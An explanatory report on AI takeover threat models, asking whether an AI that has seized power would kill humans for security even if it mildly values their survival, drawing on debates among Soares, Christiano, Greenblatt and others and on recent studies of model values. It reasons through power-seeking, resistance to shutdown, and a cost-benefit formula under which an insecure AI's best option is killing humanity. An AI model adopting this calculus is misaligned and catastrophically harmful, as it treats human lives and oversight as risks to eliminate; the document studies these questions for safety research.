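# Security reasons an AI that has taken power might kill humans even if it cares about them a little

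## The question and the background it needs

Researchers who study the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence often ask whether an AI might take power from humanity. What it would then do with people is a separate question. Suppose an AI controls the armies, power stations and factories, and would prefer, other things being equal, that humans go on living. About eight billion people are still alive, and they never agreed to its rule. They might sabotage its machinery or compete with it for energy and materials. Since humans have already built one powerful AI, they might also build another that could challenge the first. The AI has to decide whether to leave these people alone, keep them under watch or kill them. It could kill them despite its small preference for their survival, because it judges them too dangerous to keep alive.

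Most of the debate about this possibility has taken place on the online forum LessWrong and on researchers' blogs. In 2023 Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation, posted *But why would the AI kill us?*, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied at length in the comments. Further exchanges followed in 2024, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. Ryan Greenblatt took up the subject again in 2025 in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, and John Clark Levin published a response in 2026.

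### Losing power and losing one's life

Greenblatt defines a takeover as AIs acting against their developers' intentions to seize effectively all power, without buying it from humans in deals the AIs honour. It would therefore not be a takeover if AIs grew rich, bought most of the world's land at prices the owners were glad to accept, and honoured the contracts, even though humans might end up with very little. The definition also excludes a dictator seizing a country with the help of obedient AIs, because a group of humans would still control the AIs.

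One AI could take over, or several could. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) treats the central danger as nearly all humans permanently losing power, whether to a single system or to several that compete and bargain with one another. The number of AIs does matter to whether they would kill humans, because AIs that fight one another have reasons to act quickly that a single AI in control lacks.

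Disempowerment is a broader idea than takeover. Humans are disempowered when they lose control over their collective future, whether or not they stay alive. The philosopher Adam Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, calls this disenfranchisement. He distinguishes it from domination, in which AIs hold illegitimate power over what people do, and incapacitation, in which people can no longer build decent everyday lives, with food, shelter and friends. Disenfranchised people might not suffer either of these severely. They could still work, raise children and grow old while AIs decided every large question about civilisation's future.

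Chimpanzees already live in something like this state. No single human or human institution rules the world, as Carlsmith observes, but chimpanzees have no part in running it. Their future depends on what humans choose to do, yet many of them are still alive.

People can also lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI could gradually replace human labour and thinking in the economy, culture and the state. Voting and consumer choice would then no longer give people the control they now have over institutions. That process is dangerous too, but this report concerns a different case, in which an AI has taken power and knows that the people it took power from may want it back.

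Greenblatt counts a takeover as causing human extinction only if it kills every human in this universe within 300 years. He also defines death, because an AI with advanced technology could do things to people that ordinary language has no settled word for. He counts it as a death if the AI alters someone's mind without informed consent, so deeply that a very different person results. Uploading, which means digitising a person's brain and running it on a computer, counts as death only if the person would object to it on reflection. If an AI uploaded everyone on Earth and disposed of their bodies, the number of deaths would therefore depend on how many of them would object.

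Extinction would necessarily disempower humans, but they could also lose power and survive. Still, Bales points out that disempowerment removes a safeguard. People who want humanity to survive now make many of the decisions that affect whether it does. After a takeover, an AI would make those decisions.

An AI can kill people without hating them. Soares gives the example of an AI that encloses the Sun in a shell of collectors, called a Dyson sphere, to get energy. Earth then freezes and everyone on it dies, although the AI's plan may have contained nothing about people.

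Writers disagree about how much it should matter to people now whether an AI takeover would kill them or only disempower them. Greenblatt thinks a moderate change in the expected number of deaths should hardly alter what people do about AI, because takeover would be terrible either way and would probably make the long-run future much worse. Soares also cares mainly about the long-run future. One commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, and that anyone who warns the public of certain death had better be right. The objection seems fair, because the claim that everyone will die needs a separate argument from the claim that everyone will lose power.

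### Reasons that serve other goals

Any such argument about security relies on the idea of an instrumental reason, which is a reason to do something because it serves another goal and not for its own sake. Someone who wants to visit New York has an instrumental reason to buy a plane ticket, but would lose that reason if a friend offered them a lift.

Carlsmith uses the example of an AI that runs an electrical grid to show how such reasons could make a faulty machine dangerous. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This is misaligned behaviour, in the sense that the system competently pursues an objective its designers did not intend. People may suffer, but only from the loss of electricity. If the same system hacks into other computers to improve its calculations, or resists when engineers try to disconnect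 it, it has begun to seek power. Its reason is instrumental, since more computing and continued operation both help it do what it was already trying to do.

Because power helps with almost any goal, agents with very different goals may end up seeking it. Philosophers and AI researchers call this idea instrumental convergence. Carlsmith borrows a list of things such agents would tend to want from Nick Bostrom and Stephen Omohundro. It includes staying in existence, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing technology and acquiring resources. He also cites an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek in a space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned reward only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for spotting them, but both teams learned to take control of the blocks and ramps because doing so tended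 to help them win. The setting was very simple, and Carlsmith questions how much planning to attribute to the agents, so the experiment illustrates the mechanism without showing how strong it would be in a system that could threaten a country.

None of this requires an AI to have feelings. When writers in this debate say that an AI "wants" or "cares about" something, they mean that it acts to bring about that outcome. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) calls it a common misconception that a misaligned AI would have to be conscious to pose a threat.

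Bales notes that humans who remained free to act might try to shut the AI down or build a competing system. An AI with almost any goal therefore has some instrumental reason to stop them. That is far from a reason to kill them. Bales suggests that it might be enough to keep people away from a small number of dangerous technologies, much as governments already do, and he doubts that AIs will seek power without limit. The AI would also weigh any instrumental reason against its other reasons, which may include wanting people to live.

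### Three routes from takeover to mass death

Greenblatt distinguishes three ways in which a takeover could kill a large share of humanity.

1. Killing helps the AI to win power or to keep it. A plan that kills many people may have a better chance of success, and failed attempts along the way could be deadly as well. If the takeover leaves the AI short of complete dominance, the survivors remain at least a slight threat, and exterminating most of them might improve its odds of staying in control.
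2. Industrial expansion makes Earth unlivable. AIs that build at enormous scale could boil the oceans with waste heat, strip the biosphere for energy and material, or take the whole planet apart. People die as a by-product unless the AI cares enough to pay for keeping them alive.
3. The AI wants people dead, or wants to change them so much that the change amounts to death. AI systems encounter humans constantly in training and might come out of it with peculiar preferences about them. An AI might, for instance, rewire everyone's brain so that people approved of it. Greenblatt thinks this unlikely, in part because an AI that reflected on its preferences would probably settle on something less specific than the condition of the humans now alive.

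Security belongs to the first of these routes, but it differs from industrial expansion because moving people into a shelter does not fully solve the AI's problem. When people die because industrial expansion boils the oceans, their deaths gain the AI only the space and material they took up. The AI could shelter them and keep building, and Greenblatt expects that an AI with only a very faint concern for humans might do that. When people die because they are a threat, the AI's problem is what they can do, and they could still do some of it in a shelter. For example, a group of engineers there could still design another AI.

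Industrial expansion becomes a security matter when AIs may fight over resources. An AI with no rivals can build a little more slowly for the sake of the people living on Earth. But if several AIs are racing one another and cannot agree to slow down together, one that pauses to spare people may lose a substantial share of resources to the others, and with it strength that it may need to defend itself.

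### Why a little care makes the question harder

An AI that is wholly indifferent to humans is the easy case, because it puts no weight on whether they live and so has reason to kill them whenever the gain exceeds the effort. Soares argues that such an AI can harvest both the Sun and the biosphere, and that the biosphere is worth harvesting as long as it yields more energy than it takes to collect. This is his answer to the common objection that Earth holds too little energy, compared with the Sun, for an AI to bother with. (He recalls, while warning that he has not checked the figure in years, that burning a square metre of biosphere releases about ten times the energy that falls on it as sunlight in a day.) The AI would also have reason to kill humans because they might build another AI. Indifference does not make death quite certain, since the AI could still find people useful to trade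 with, or worry about how some other powerful being would react.

Soares meant his post to cover only this case, and he added a note at the top saying so after Christiano and others pressed him on AIs that care a little. He had already granted in the post that care would change the outcome. For example, the number of horses fell sharply after the car was invented, but many of those that remain are alive because some people like having them around.

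Mild care means valuing human survival enough to give up a very small share of all resources for it, such as a billionth or a trillionth. That may be plenty to keep people alive through industrial expansion, because Greenblatt estimates that doing so would take well under a billionth of what the AI could eventually obtain. He does not think such weak motives would do much to reduce deaths by the first route, where sparing people carries some risk that the survivors will cause the AI to lose power. He writes that if the AI lacks full control after the takeover, exterminating most people might slightly or significantly raise its odds of keeping power.

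The forum post *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts that humanity will survive without power, and its argument depends on survival being "trivially cheap and completely safe to ensure". Discussions of whether an AI would spare humanity have tended to focus on how few resources this would take. But an AI that cares only mildly about humans would also have to be convinced that keeping them alive was safe. It could be willing to provide all the resources needed to feed and house humanity and still refuse to accept the risk of leaving humans alive.

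The size of that risk depends heavily on how capable the AI has become. Bales observes that a weak system could not gain power over humans, while a sufficiently strong one would have little to fear from them and little use for their labour. Controlling humans would be both possible and worthwhile only in a range of capability between the two. Bales is discussing control rather than killing, but the same reasoning applies to an AI that might kill humans to protect itself. AI capabilities may grow smoothly enough for some system to pass through that range. It is also possible that the range does not exist, because any AI strong enough to overpower humanity would already be too strong to fear it.

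## What it means for an AI to care mildly about humans

The idea of an AI that would spend a billionth or a trillionth of its resources on people comes mainly from Christiano. In his exchanges with Soares, he called this trait "kindness" and defined an agent as kind to the extent that it uses its resources to help existing weak agents get what they want. An AI that cleared the Earth to make room for happier creatures of its own design would not count as kind to humans, however much it spent on those creatures. Christiano also limited the discussion to tiny amounts of kindness, enough for an AI to make a trivial effort for a weaker species but not a big sacrifice.

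By his estimate, a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year in total. On the same scale, a billionth is $100,000 and a thousandth is $100 billion. He thinks most societies would spend far more than a trillionth on goals they care about only weakly, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure do not exist. He estimates humanity's kindness towards weak agents of all kinds at well over a millionth of its resources.

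One of his examples is the cow. He argues that people care a little about what cows want, so they don't kill cows for arbitrarily insignificant reasons, only when doing so meaningfully helps them achieve something else. People still kill a great many cows, so this degree of care offers little reassurance. It protects weaker beings only when the stronger ones would gain very little by killing them.

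### Four ways to care a little

People who say that an AI might "care a little" about humans can mean at least four things, and an AI could have any one of these dispositions without the others.

An AI that cares mildly about humans might spend a fixed share of its resources on them. If the share is a billionth, it would spend a billionth of a planet's resources on humans when it controls one planet, and a whole galaxy's resources when it controls a billion galaxies. The kindness Christiano describes is of this type.

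The AI might instead place a fixed value on human survival. It would then choose a universe with people over an otherwise identical one without them, but it may well choose one more galaxy over people. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes for Redwood Research expected most AIs to prefer a universe with humans, other things being equal, because humans appear so much in the training data. The commenter did not expect biological humans to survive, however, because an AI could do an enormous amount of computing with the matter and energy they need.

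An AI might also obey a rule against killing, much as a person keeps a promise without constantly reconsidering it. The rule would apply however rich the AI became, and a strict one would hold even when killing had become useful, which the other dispositions don't guarantee. But the protection depends heavily on the wording, since a ban on killing may permit letting people die. An AI that blocked out the Sun with solar collectors, for example, might class the resulting deaths from cold as a side effect. Vladimir Nesov, another participant in the debate, suggested something broader, in which the AI treats people and their surroundings as a closed system, gives that system some resources and does not interfere with it.

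Finally, an AI might like human-like things. This may be the least protective of the four, because the AI can satisfy the liking without keeping any particular person alive. In Christiano's cow example, someone who only enjoyed the look of cows would do better with specially designed cow-shaped objects, whereas someone who is kind to cows cares what the actual animals want. Another commenter compared the substitute to a plush toy that satisfies a wish for a pet. Oliver Habryka, who helps to run LessWrong, thinks that if an AI did care about something human-like, it would probably be an exaggerated ideal that suited the AI better than real people do. Soares does not count it as survival if the AI builds an improved imitation of humanity and lets the original die.

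### Peaches, apples and galaxies

One of the sharper objections to Greenblatt concerns the difference between giving humans a fixed share of resources and placing a fixed value on them. A commenter imagined that preserving Earth would leave the AI with one fewer galaxy out of the billion it could otherwise reach, and asked why an AI that cares only slightly about humans would give up roughly a hundred billion stars for them. By analogy, someone who values peaches at $5 and apples at $0.05 would buy only peaches, rather than devote 1% of the pantry to apples, unless they also wanted variety.

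Suppose an AI has total resources W, and keeping people alive takes an amount c. An AI that sets aside a share s of its resources for people will keep them alive whenever c is less than sW. An AI that gives human survival a fixed value v, and values each unit of resources at p, will do so whenever v is greater than pc. As W grows, the first AI sets aside more for people, but the second AI's decision doesn't change unless each further galaxy is worth less to it than the last. In that case p falls as W grows, and even a small v may be enough to keep people alive. The commenter thought Greenblatt had assumed such diminishing returns without saying so.

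Greenblatt replied that he had not assumed diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He used "slight caring" to mean a willingness to give up a tiny share of one's resources, and he would call the attitude towards apples a slight preference. He conceded that an AI concerned only with the final arrangement of matter in the universe would have no reason to keep humans, who just happened to be using some of that matter first. But he wrote that people are often not like that, and that even fairly utilitarian people probably would not kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

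Even with these terms defined, it is unclear which kind of care an AI would have. The commenter answered that relative caring describes humans well but is a poor fit for a generic agent produced by reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding what it does. Another participant called it absurd to expect a superintelligence to share the human habit of neglecting scale, since that habit would damage its abilities elsewhere. Greenblatt claims only that it is plausible that an advanced AI's preferences would not simply grow in proportion to resources. An AI might also have so many small causes that humans are left out. If it had more than a billion causes of equal weight, it could not give each of them a billionth of its resources.

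The original commenter also made a point about planning that affects how mild care could be tested. An AI with a weak preference for preserving Earth might sometimes choose to preserve it when asked for a quick answer, but a long plan gives it many chances to switch to something it prefers. If it had a 10% chance of sticking with Earth at each of ten separate decisions, it would have a one in ten billion chance of completing the plan.

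### Whether an AI would be kind

Christiano has two main reasons for expecting a little kindness. One is that the preferences of minds seem messy, with many loosely connected parts. If an AI's preferences had a trillion equal parts, one kind part would make a trillionth of them kind. If each part independently had a one-in-a-trillion chance of being kind, the chance of at least one kind part would be about 63%. If instead either all the parts were kind or none were, the chance would be only one in a trillion, so the argument depends on the parts being loosely connected. The other reason is that selection hardly acts against a trait that uses so few resources.

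His other reason is that humans, the only smart minds anyone has observed, have a level of kindness above a millionth. He took Soares and Yudkowsky to be about 90% confident that an AI's kindness would be below a trillionth, a million times less, and he found that confidence hard to justify from a single example.

Humans are only one case, which is weak evidence, and a species might easily mistake its own quirks for universal traits. Christiano accepts this for a taste like art, since humans ask whether an AI would enjoy art only because they happen to enjoy it. But he does not think the question of whether an AI would kill its makers is biased in the same way, because any species that built a powerful AI would ask that question, whether or not the species was kind.

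Yudkowsky attributes human kindness to a string of accidents. Early humans had to trade favours, they were not clever enough to keep exact track of kin and debts, and they used empathy to predict one another. Christiano thinks that having so many separate causes makes kindness look less unusual, because other minds will have their own causes for it. An AI, for example, learns by imitating people, many of them kind, and its developers reward it for treating people well. He concedes that evolution shaped human motives while humans were still fairly dim, whereas developers keep training an AI as it becomes smarter. If that training often made kindness a serious handicap, the kindness would eventually disappear.

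Soares calls the trait "pseudokindness" because he thinks the word "kindness" implies too much. He grants that if an AI devoted a trillionth of its resources to satisfying people's preferences in precisely the right way, the people now alive would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future. But he doubts that an AI would do it in the right way. It might grant every wish, leaving only the most careful people unharmed. It would also have to decide whether satisfying a baby's preferences includes letting the baby grow up. Soares doubts that even humans have the trait as Christiano defines it. He guesses that if people met a young alien civilisation, they would want to teach it the meaning of friendship before granting its wishes.

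In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up preferences from whatever it read about. They suspect that doing so is a human peculiarity connected with peer pressure and tribal life. Even if an AI did acquire a small preference for "free people getting what they want", they argue, its other preferences would interfere. People who love nature might still remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity would probably want to change it too. The AI could also interpret the preference in many ways. It might hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years, or count nearly every life form as a person and build a paradise for nematodes. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations of the many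 ways to care slightly, not as predictions.

Christiano answered that ordinary helpers consult the people they are helping. If those people object to a plan, especially one that would kill them, the helper tries another. This requires some respect for autonomy but no complete theory of what people would want on ideal reflection. Soares replied that the danger was instead that people would agree to one step after another and end up with an outcome they would have rejected at the start.

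The narrow-target argument seems stronger against a good future than against survival. In several of Yudkowsky and Soares's examples, humans are still alive, though badly off. As one commenter remarked, not wanting to die is also among the most obvious human preferences, and an AI that tracked human wishes even crudely could hardly overlook it. Soares told Christiano that their conversation had shifted him somewhat towards expecting an AI to keep existing humans alive and warp them in a direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought the argument supported at least a one in a thousand chance of this outcome, and was unsure where he would finally settle. This concession is limited, because Greenblatt's definition of death includes sufficiently deep alteration without consent.

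Habryka worries instead that an AI's kindness might not survive hard thinking. Modern people stopped trying to please their ancestors' gods and spirits because they no longer believe these exist, not because they became cruel. A very capable AI might likewise decide that "the preferences of existing weak agents" doesn't refer to anything real, or see no reason to favour creatures that happen to be alive over others it could create. Christiano doubts that humans, given enough time to reflect, would lose 99% of their kindness towards existing beings, though neither he nor Habryka can cite a mind that has gone through that much reflection.

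An AI with a messy mix of values could have cruel preferences as well as kind ones. One commenter asked why an AI with a trillionth of kindness would not also have a trillionth of pleasure in its enemies' suffering. Christiano finds it plausible that an AI would have preferences about humans that conflict with what humans want, and he includes this in his estimate that an AI takeover has about a 50% chance of killing billions of people. He expects AI training to favor spite less than human evolution did, because he sees little that an AI would gain from spite during training.

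### Putting numbers on it

Christiano thinks the chance that an AI would care at all could be as low as 50%, but not as low as 10%. In the notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt guesses there is about an 85% chance that an AI would have at least a small motivation to keep humans alive, and about a 30% chance that it would have a large one, meaning more than a thousandth of resources. Both figures include motivation from the AI's own values and from payment by others, such as aliens, who want humans kept alive.

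In later comments, Greenblatt estimated the two separately. He put the chance that an AI would itself care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of its resources at about 35%, and the chance that it would be paid to do so at about 75%, provided that the AI takes such deals seriously and nobody pays more for some other outcome. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − (0.65 × 0.25), or roughly 84%, which is very close to his original figure. But he agrees that they are linked, since a world in which minds tend to be kind would contain both kinder AIs and more generous aliens. The combined chance should therefore be lower than 84%, because the two are more likely to fail together. He said he was perhaps a bit less optimistic than before.

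For anyone who doubts the payments, the starting estimate is therefore 35%. Even that figure is uncertain, because elsewhere in the discussion Greenblatt put the chance of sufficient kindness at roughly 50%, while a sceptical commenter would allow no more than about 25% and personally favoured much less. Greenblatt also sees about a 20% chance that a small motivation would fail to save people from industrial expansion, partly because people and organisations are bad at acting on extremely small priorities, and an AI might likewise never get round to it.

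The 30% figure matters more for security because Greenblatt thinks a large motivation could greatly reduce the deaths caused by an AI winning or keeping power.

### What today's models reveal

In 2025 Mazeika and colleagues reported that existing language models value human life in a consistent way. They had models choose repeatedly between pairs of outcomes and found that the choices fitted a stable ranking, which was more coherent in larger models.

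Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated a smaller version with five models and 50 outcomes, placing each choice within different tasks, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post or a school essay. The broad order of outcomes was stable, with an average correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but finer comparisons changed. For the typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate at which a model traded one for the other was 2.47 times the lowest, and the monetary value of a human life nearly doubled between contexts. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. In three of the other four contexts, it did so for no region.

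If an AI cares mildly about humans, it hardly matters whether it cares twice as much in one setting as in another. It might give up a thousandth of its resources in one and half a thousandth in the other, but either share would be far more than enough to keep people alive. A change in how the AI ranks what it values is more troubling, because in some settings it would put something else ahead of a human life.

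Other tests find less structure in models' values. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, wrote seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, running from less to more desirable, and compared every version with the same 30 alternatives. A coherent chooser should never pick an outcome less often when it improves. GPT-5.4 passed in 41.3% of comparisons without time to reason and in 58.6% with reasoning. The smaller GPT-5.4 Mini did better both times, at 54.1% and 74.3%. The test is strict, since one small dip counts as failure, but the results don't support the hope that models automatically develop consistent values as they get larger. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) likewise found weak or unstable orderings in most of its sets of moral trade-offs.

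Some model behaviour looks more like following a rule than valuing human lives. *CORDA* (2026) put ten models through versions of the trolley problem. All ten would pull a lever to divert harm from five people to one in over 90% of runs, yet most let five patients die when saving them meant killing a healthy person for transplants. *CORDA* suggests that the models have learned which outputs earn low scores in safety training. If so, the rule is partly against producing harmful-sounding text, and an AI that no longer expected to be scored might not follow it. Putting humans first is not a firm rule either. In *ABHBench* (2026), which sets human interests against those of androids, models readily sacrificed the android in two versions of the dilemma but stopped prioritising humans in another.

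Mild care also has to affect what an AI does, and the evidence for this is weaker still. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) had seven models rank outcomes, many of them lives saved in different groups. They then told the models that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if their essay, translation or other piece of writing won a competition. Judges preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. When the models were simply urged to try hard, judges preferred their work 76.8% of the time. Essay quality is an odd measure of concern for human life, but the result means we can't assume that a model will work for the outcomes it ranks highly.

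*HarvestBench* (2026) tests whether models controlling a machine will give something up to avoid driving over animals, which is closer to the case of a strong agent with weaker creatures in its way. Results varied widely across nine models and 7,201 decisions. When the researchers removed the references to moral behaviour from the instructions, the models almost always ran the animals over. The models also hit wild animals more often than farm animals, which suggests they were partly protecting somebody's property.

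Animals are a poor stand-in for people, because developers train models much harder not to harm people. None of these systems has had to decide what to do with a growing empire, so the results cannot distinguish a fixed share from a fixed value. Yudkowsky and Soares would add that good behaviour in today's settings is little guide to how an AI would behave with vastly more options. Christiano's side can answer that imitating humans has clearly left models with habits that favour human life, and that a very small remnant of those habits might be enough. The animals in *HarvestBench* cannot fight back, so a test closer to the security problem would give a model a goal, put people in a position to thwart it, and measure how much risk the model accepted for their sake.

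## The security argument, step by step

An AI that cares mildly about people would give up a little to keep them alive. According to the security argument, it would kill them all the same, because sparing them also means accepting a danger. The argument has four premises:

1. Living humans carry some security risk, which is the chance that they cause the AI to lose some or all of what it controls.
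2. The AI's whole future is at stake.
3. Killing people lowers the risk more than any alternative does.
4. The reduction in risk is worth more to the AI than human survival is.

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares expects killing people who might build another superintelligence to be easier than monitoring them, since clever people would try to subvert the monitoring. That is reason enough for the indifferent AI he had in mind. An AI that cares about people a little would kill them only if the risk and effort it saved outweighed the value it places on them, and Soares does not estimate how much it would save.

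### Are the premises true?

No AI could be certain that eight billion people would never harm it, so it is hard to deny that they pose some risk. One commenter under Soares's post doubted that this risk would matter much, because a superintelligence has more to fear from the successors it builds, which might not share its goals. Another replied that a superintelligence could have more than one problem at a time. Both may be right. The premise that humans pose some risk would be true even if the risk were one in a trillion trillion, so it adds little support to the argument until someone estimates how large the risk is.

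The claim that the AI's whole future is at stake relies on self-preservation, which *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) counts among the instrumental goals. An AI can no longer pursue its goals at all if people shut it down or another AI defeats it. But most of the harm that people could do is much less serious. If they burned down a data centre, for example, the AI would lose only that data centre. The claim is therefore true of only a few threats, such as defeat by a rival AI.

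Dead people pose no threat, but the process of killing them may be dangerous. An AI that begins to exterminate people gives everyone still alive a reason to fight it, and it may lose human helpers it still needs. In his notes for Redwood Research, Greenblatt writes that killing fewer people would plausibly help an AI keep human allies through a transitional period.

The AI could also remove much of the danger without killing people. One commenter under Soares's post suggested that it could destroy human technology, since eight billion people without technology would not build a superintelligence any time soon. The commenter admitted that most people depend on global supply chains and might die anyway. Another suggested confiscating the advanced computer chips, and thought that fear of a rival would by itself lead an AI to kill people only in a very narrow range of cases. An AI that cares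 a little about people would choose such a measure if the extra safety from killing them were worth less to it than keeping them alive.

The remaining premise is that the AI values the reduction in risk more than human survival. Both values may be extremely small, and most of the disagreement is over which is larger. Even if all four premises hold, they show only that the AI has an incentive to kill humans. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that self-protective behaviour in general is worthwhile only when its expected benefits outweigh its downsides, and that an idealised incentive doesn't show that a real, trained system will act on it.

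### Putting the options on one scale

An AI that has taken power could leave people free, guard them, keep them as running uploads, keep them as stored scans, or kill them. One simple formula covers all five options:

**value = c·s − p·L − r**

Here c is the value the AI places on human survival, as a share of the value of everything it could ever control. For each option, s measures how far the AI counts the option as human survival, from 0 to 1. The chance that humans cause a loss under that option is p, and L is the share of its resources the AI would then lose. Finally, r is what the AI gives up to maintain the option, including food, guards and any delay to its expansion. The AI picks the option with the highest value.

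If the AI kills everyone, s is zero, so it prefers guarding to killing when c·s is greater than the extra expected loss plus the extra upkeep that guarding brings. Only the differences between options matter, so we can measure p and r as increases over the risk and upkeep that would remain if everyone were dead.

The table shows this calculation for an insecure AI, which humans could still defeat or seriously damage, and for a secure one, which they could not. All resources are set to 1, human survival is worth a billionth of them (c = 10⁻⁹), and any loss is total (L = 1). The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these quantities.

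| AI | Option | s | p | r | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Leave free | 1 | 5 × 10⁻² | 0 | about −0.05 |
| Insecure | Guard | 1 | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹² | about −0.01 |
| Insecure | Kill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Secure | Leave free | 1 | 10⁻⁸ | 0 | −9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Secure | Guard | 1 | 10⁻¹³ | 10⁻¹² | about 10⁻⁹ |
| Secure | Kill | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these numbers, the insecure AI kills people because doing so avoids a one-in-a-hundred chance of losing everything, which matters to it ten million times as much as their survival. The secure AI's mild care is enough for it to keep people alive, but under guard rather than free. The risk of keeping them alive this way and the resources used to guard them together matter to it about a nine-hundredth as much as their survival.

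The insecure AI would spare people only if c were more than a hundredth of all resources. Greenblatt starts to call a motivation large at a thousandth, which would still be ten times too small. His example of a motivation that could prevent much of this killing is the AI having human survival as one of its top priorities, which most people would not call mild care.

He guesses that, if industrial expansion does not wipe out humanity, the takeover itself would kill about 25% of people in expectation, with a 5% chance of killing everyone. These figures include deaths while the AI is still winning power and deaths in failed attempts by other AIs, so the part due to an AI protecting what it already holds must be smaller. By comparison, he gives a 15% chance of extinction from industrial expansion.

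An AI that would willingly protect people for a million years once it was secure might still kill them before then. People disagree about how long that insecure period would last. Soares told Christiano that he did not expect drawn-out fights over resources, and attributed their disagreement to different views of how hard it is for a single AI to gain a decisive advantage. If an AI can gain one quickly, it spends little time insecure, which is when the security argument is strongest. This reason to kill therefore applies less in Soares's rapid scenario than in Christiano's slower one.

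The resources humans use and the risk they pose also have to fit within the same small budget. Yudkowsky estimates in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that leaving a gap in a Dyson sphere to let sunlight reach Earth would take 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of an AI's income. He compares this to asking Bernard Arnault for $77 out of $170 billion. If c is 10⁻⁹, the AI would provide the sunlight and have 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ left over. A one-in-a-billion risk of total loss would use up more than that, so the AI would kill people even though it had been willing to give them sunlight.

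Sometimes r is negative because the creatures that pose a threat are also useful. *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* gives the example of gelada monkeys, which let Ethiopian wolves wander among their young even though the wolves could easily eat them. The leading explanation is that the wolves keep other predators away and the monkeys help the wolves find rodents. Living alongside a threat makes sense when the benefit is larger than the danger, but this example doesn't show whether humans would be of any use to a superintelligence.

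Uploads and scans go into the formula in the same way. They may lower p a lot, but it is much harder to say what value of s to give them.

### Would guards be enough?

The main reply to the security argument is that a powerful AI could make humans harmless without killing them, using almost none of its resources. Christiano accepts that killing most people might be the easiest way for a weak AI to prevail in a conflict, but he calls the benefit a rounding error for a very powerful one. He writes that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being "seriously inconvenienced by humanity". He concludes that when the resources and risk involved are this small, even a tiny preference for or against human survival would determine whether humans survive.

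Another commenter, apparently the researcher Carl Shulman, suggested that the AI could assign several superintelligent police to guard each human. The police could also staff the human habitat and run its machinery. Running them would not take much energy compared with what human bodies use, and the AI would only be copying defences it already relied on everywhere else.

Keeping humans alive would take a tiny fraction of the Sun's energy. A human body uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use roughly 8 × 10¹¹ watts. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so humanity's share is about two parts in a thousand trillion. Even if growing food and running the police multiplied this a hundredfold, the total would be about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output.

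So r is plausibly tiny for an AI that has a star's worth of energy. The police also have to be reliable, and adding more of them may not help much. If three guards each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is one in a billion, but if they are copies with the same flaw, it may still be one in a thousand. The commenter's point that the AI would use the same defences elsewhere partly answers this, because an AI whose ordinary defences had such a flaw would be in trouble with or without humans, but humans living among the guards would have years to look for it.

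Taken at face value, Christiano's two figures imply that the AI would kill humans. If it values human survival at a trillionth of its resources, and guarding against humans leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of losing everything, then the expected loss from sparing them is 10⁻⁹ of its resources, a thousand times what their survival is worth to it. This holds even if guarding takes no resources. Christiano did write "much less than" one in a billion, but the risk would have to be below one in a trillion for that much care to outweigh it.

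His reply still holds because of the word "inconvenienced". An AI that humans have seriously inconvenienced has not necessarily lost everything. Suppose the worst they could do was delay its expansion by a month, which on Greenblatt's estimate would lose it well under a billionth of its eventual resources. If L is a billionth and p is also a billionth, the expected loss is 10⁻¹⁸, which is a million times less than care worth a trillionth, so the AI now keeps people alive even though its guards and the chance of trouble are the same as before.

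The result therefore depends on L. If p is one in a billion and c is a trillionth, the AI breaks even when L is a thousandth, ignoring the running cost. In practice each threat has its own p and L, and the AI has to add up the products. Arson might be fairly likely but do almost no damage, while nearly all of the total could come from an extremely unlikely threat that could take everything, such as a rival AI.

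How long the guards must work also matters, because p covers the whole time that people remain alive. A risk of one in ten trillion a year adds up to about one in a billion over 10,000 years. The danger would probably fall over time, because an AI that had spread to other stars would have less to lose from anything that happened on Earth, and its guards might improve. Most of the danger would then come early.

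An AI might also struggle to be sure of numbers this small. The secure AI in the table puts the risk under guarding at 10⁻¹³. Suppose it thinks there is a one-in-100,000 chance that it has overlooked something important, in which case the true risk is one in a thousand. That doubt alone adds 10⁻⁸ to the expected loss, ten times the value it places on human survival. An AI with mild care would therefore spare people only if it trusted its assessment more than any human engineer could justify. A superintelligence might manage this. It might instead ignore such small probabilities, as people generally do, but then it might also ignore a value as small as a billionth.

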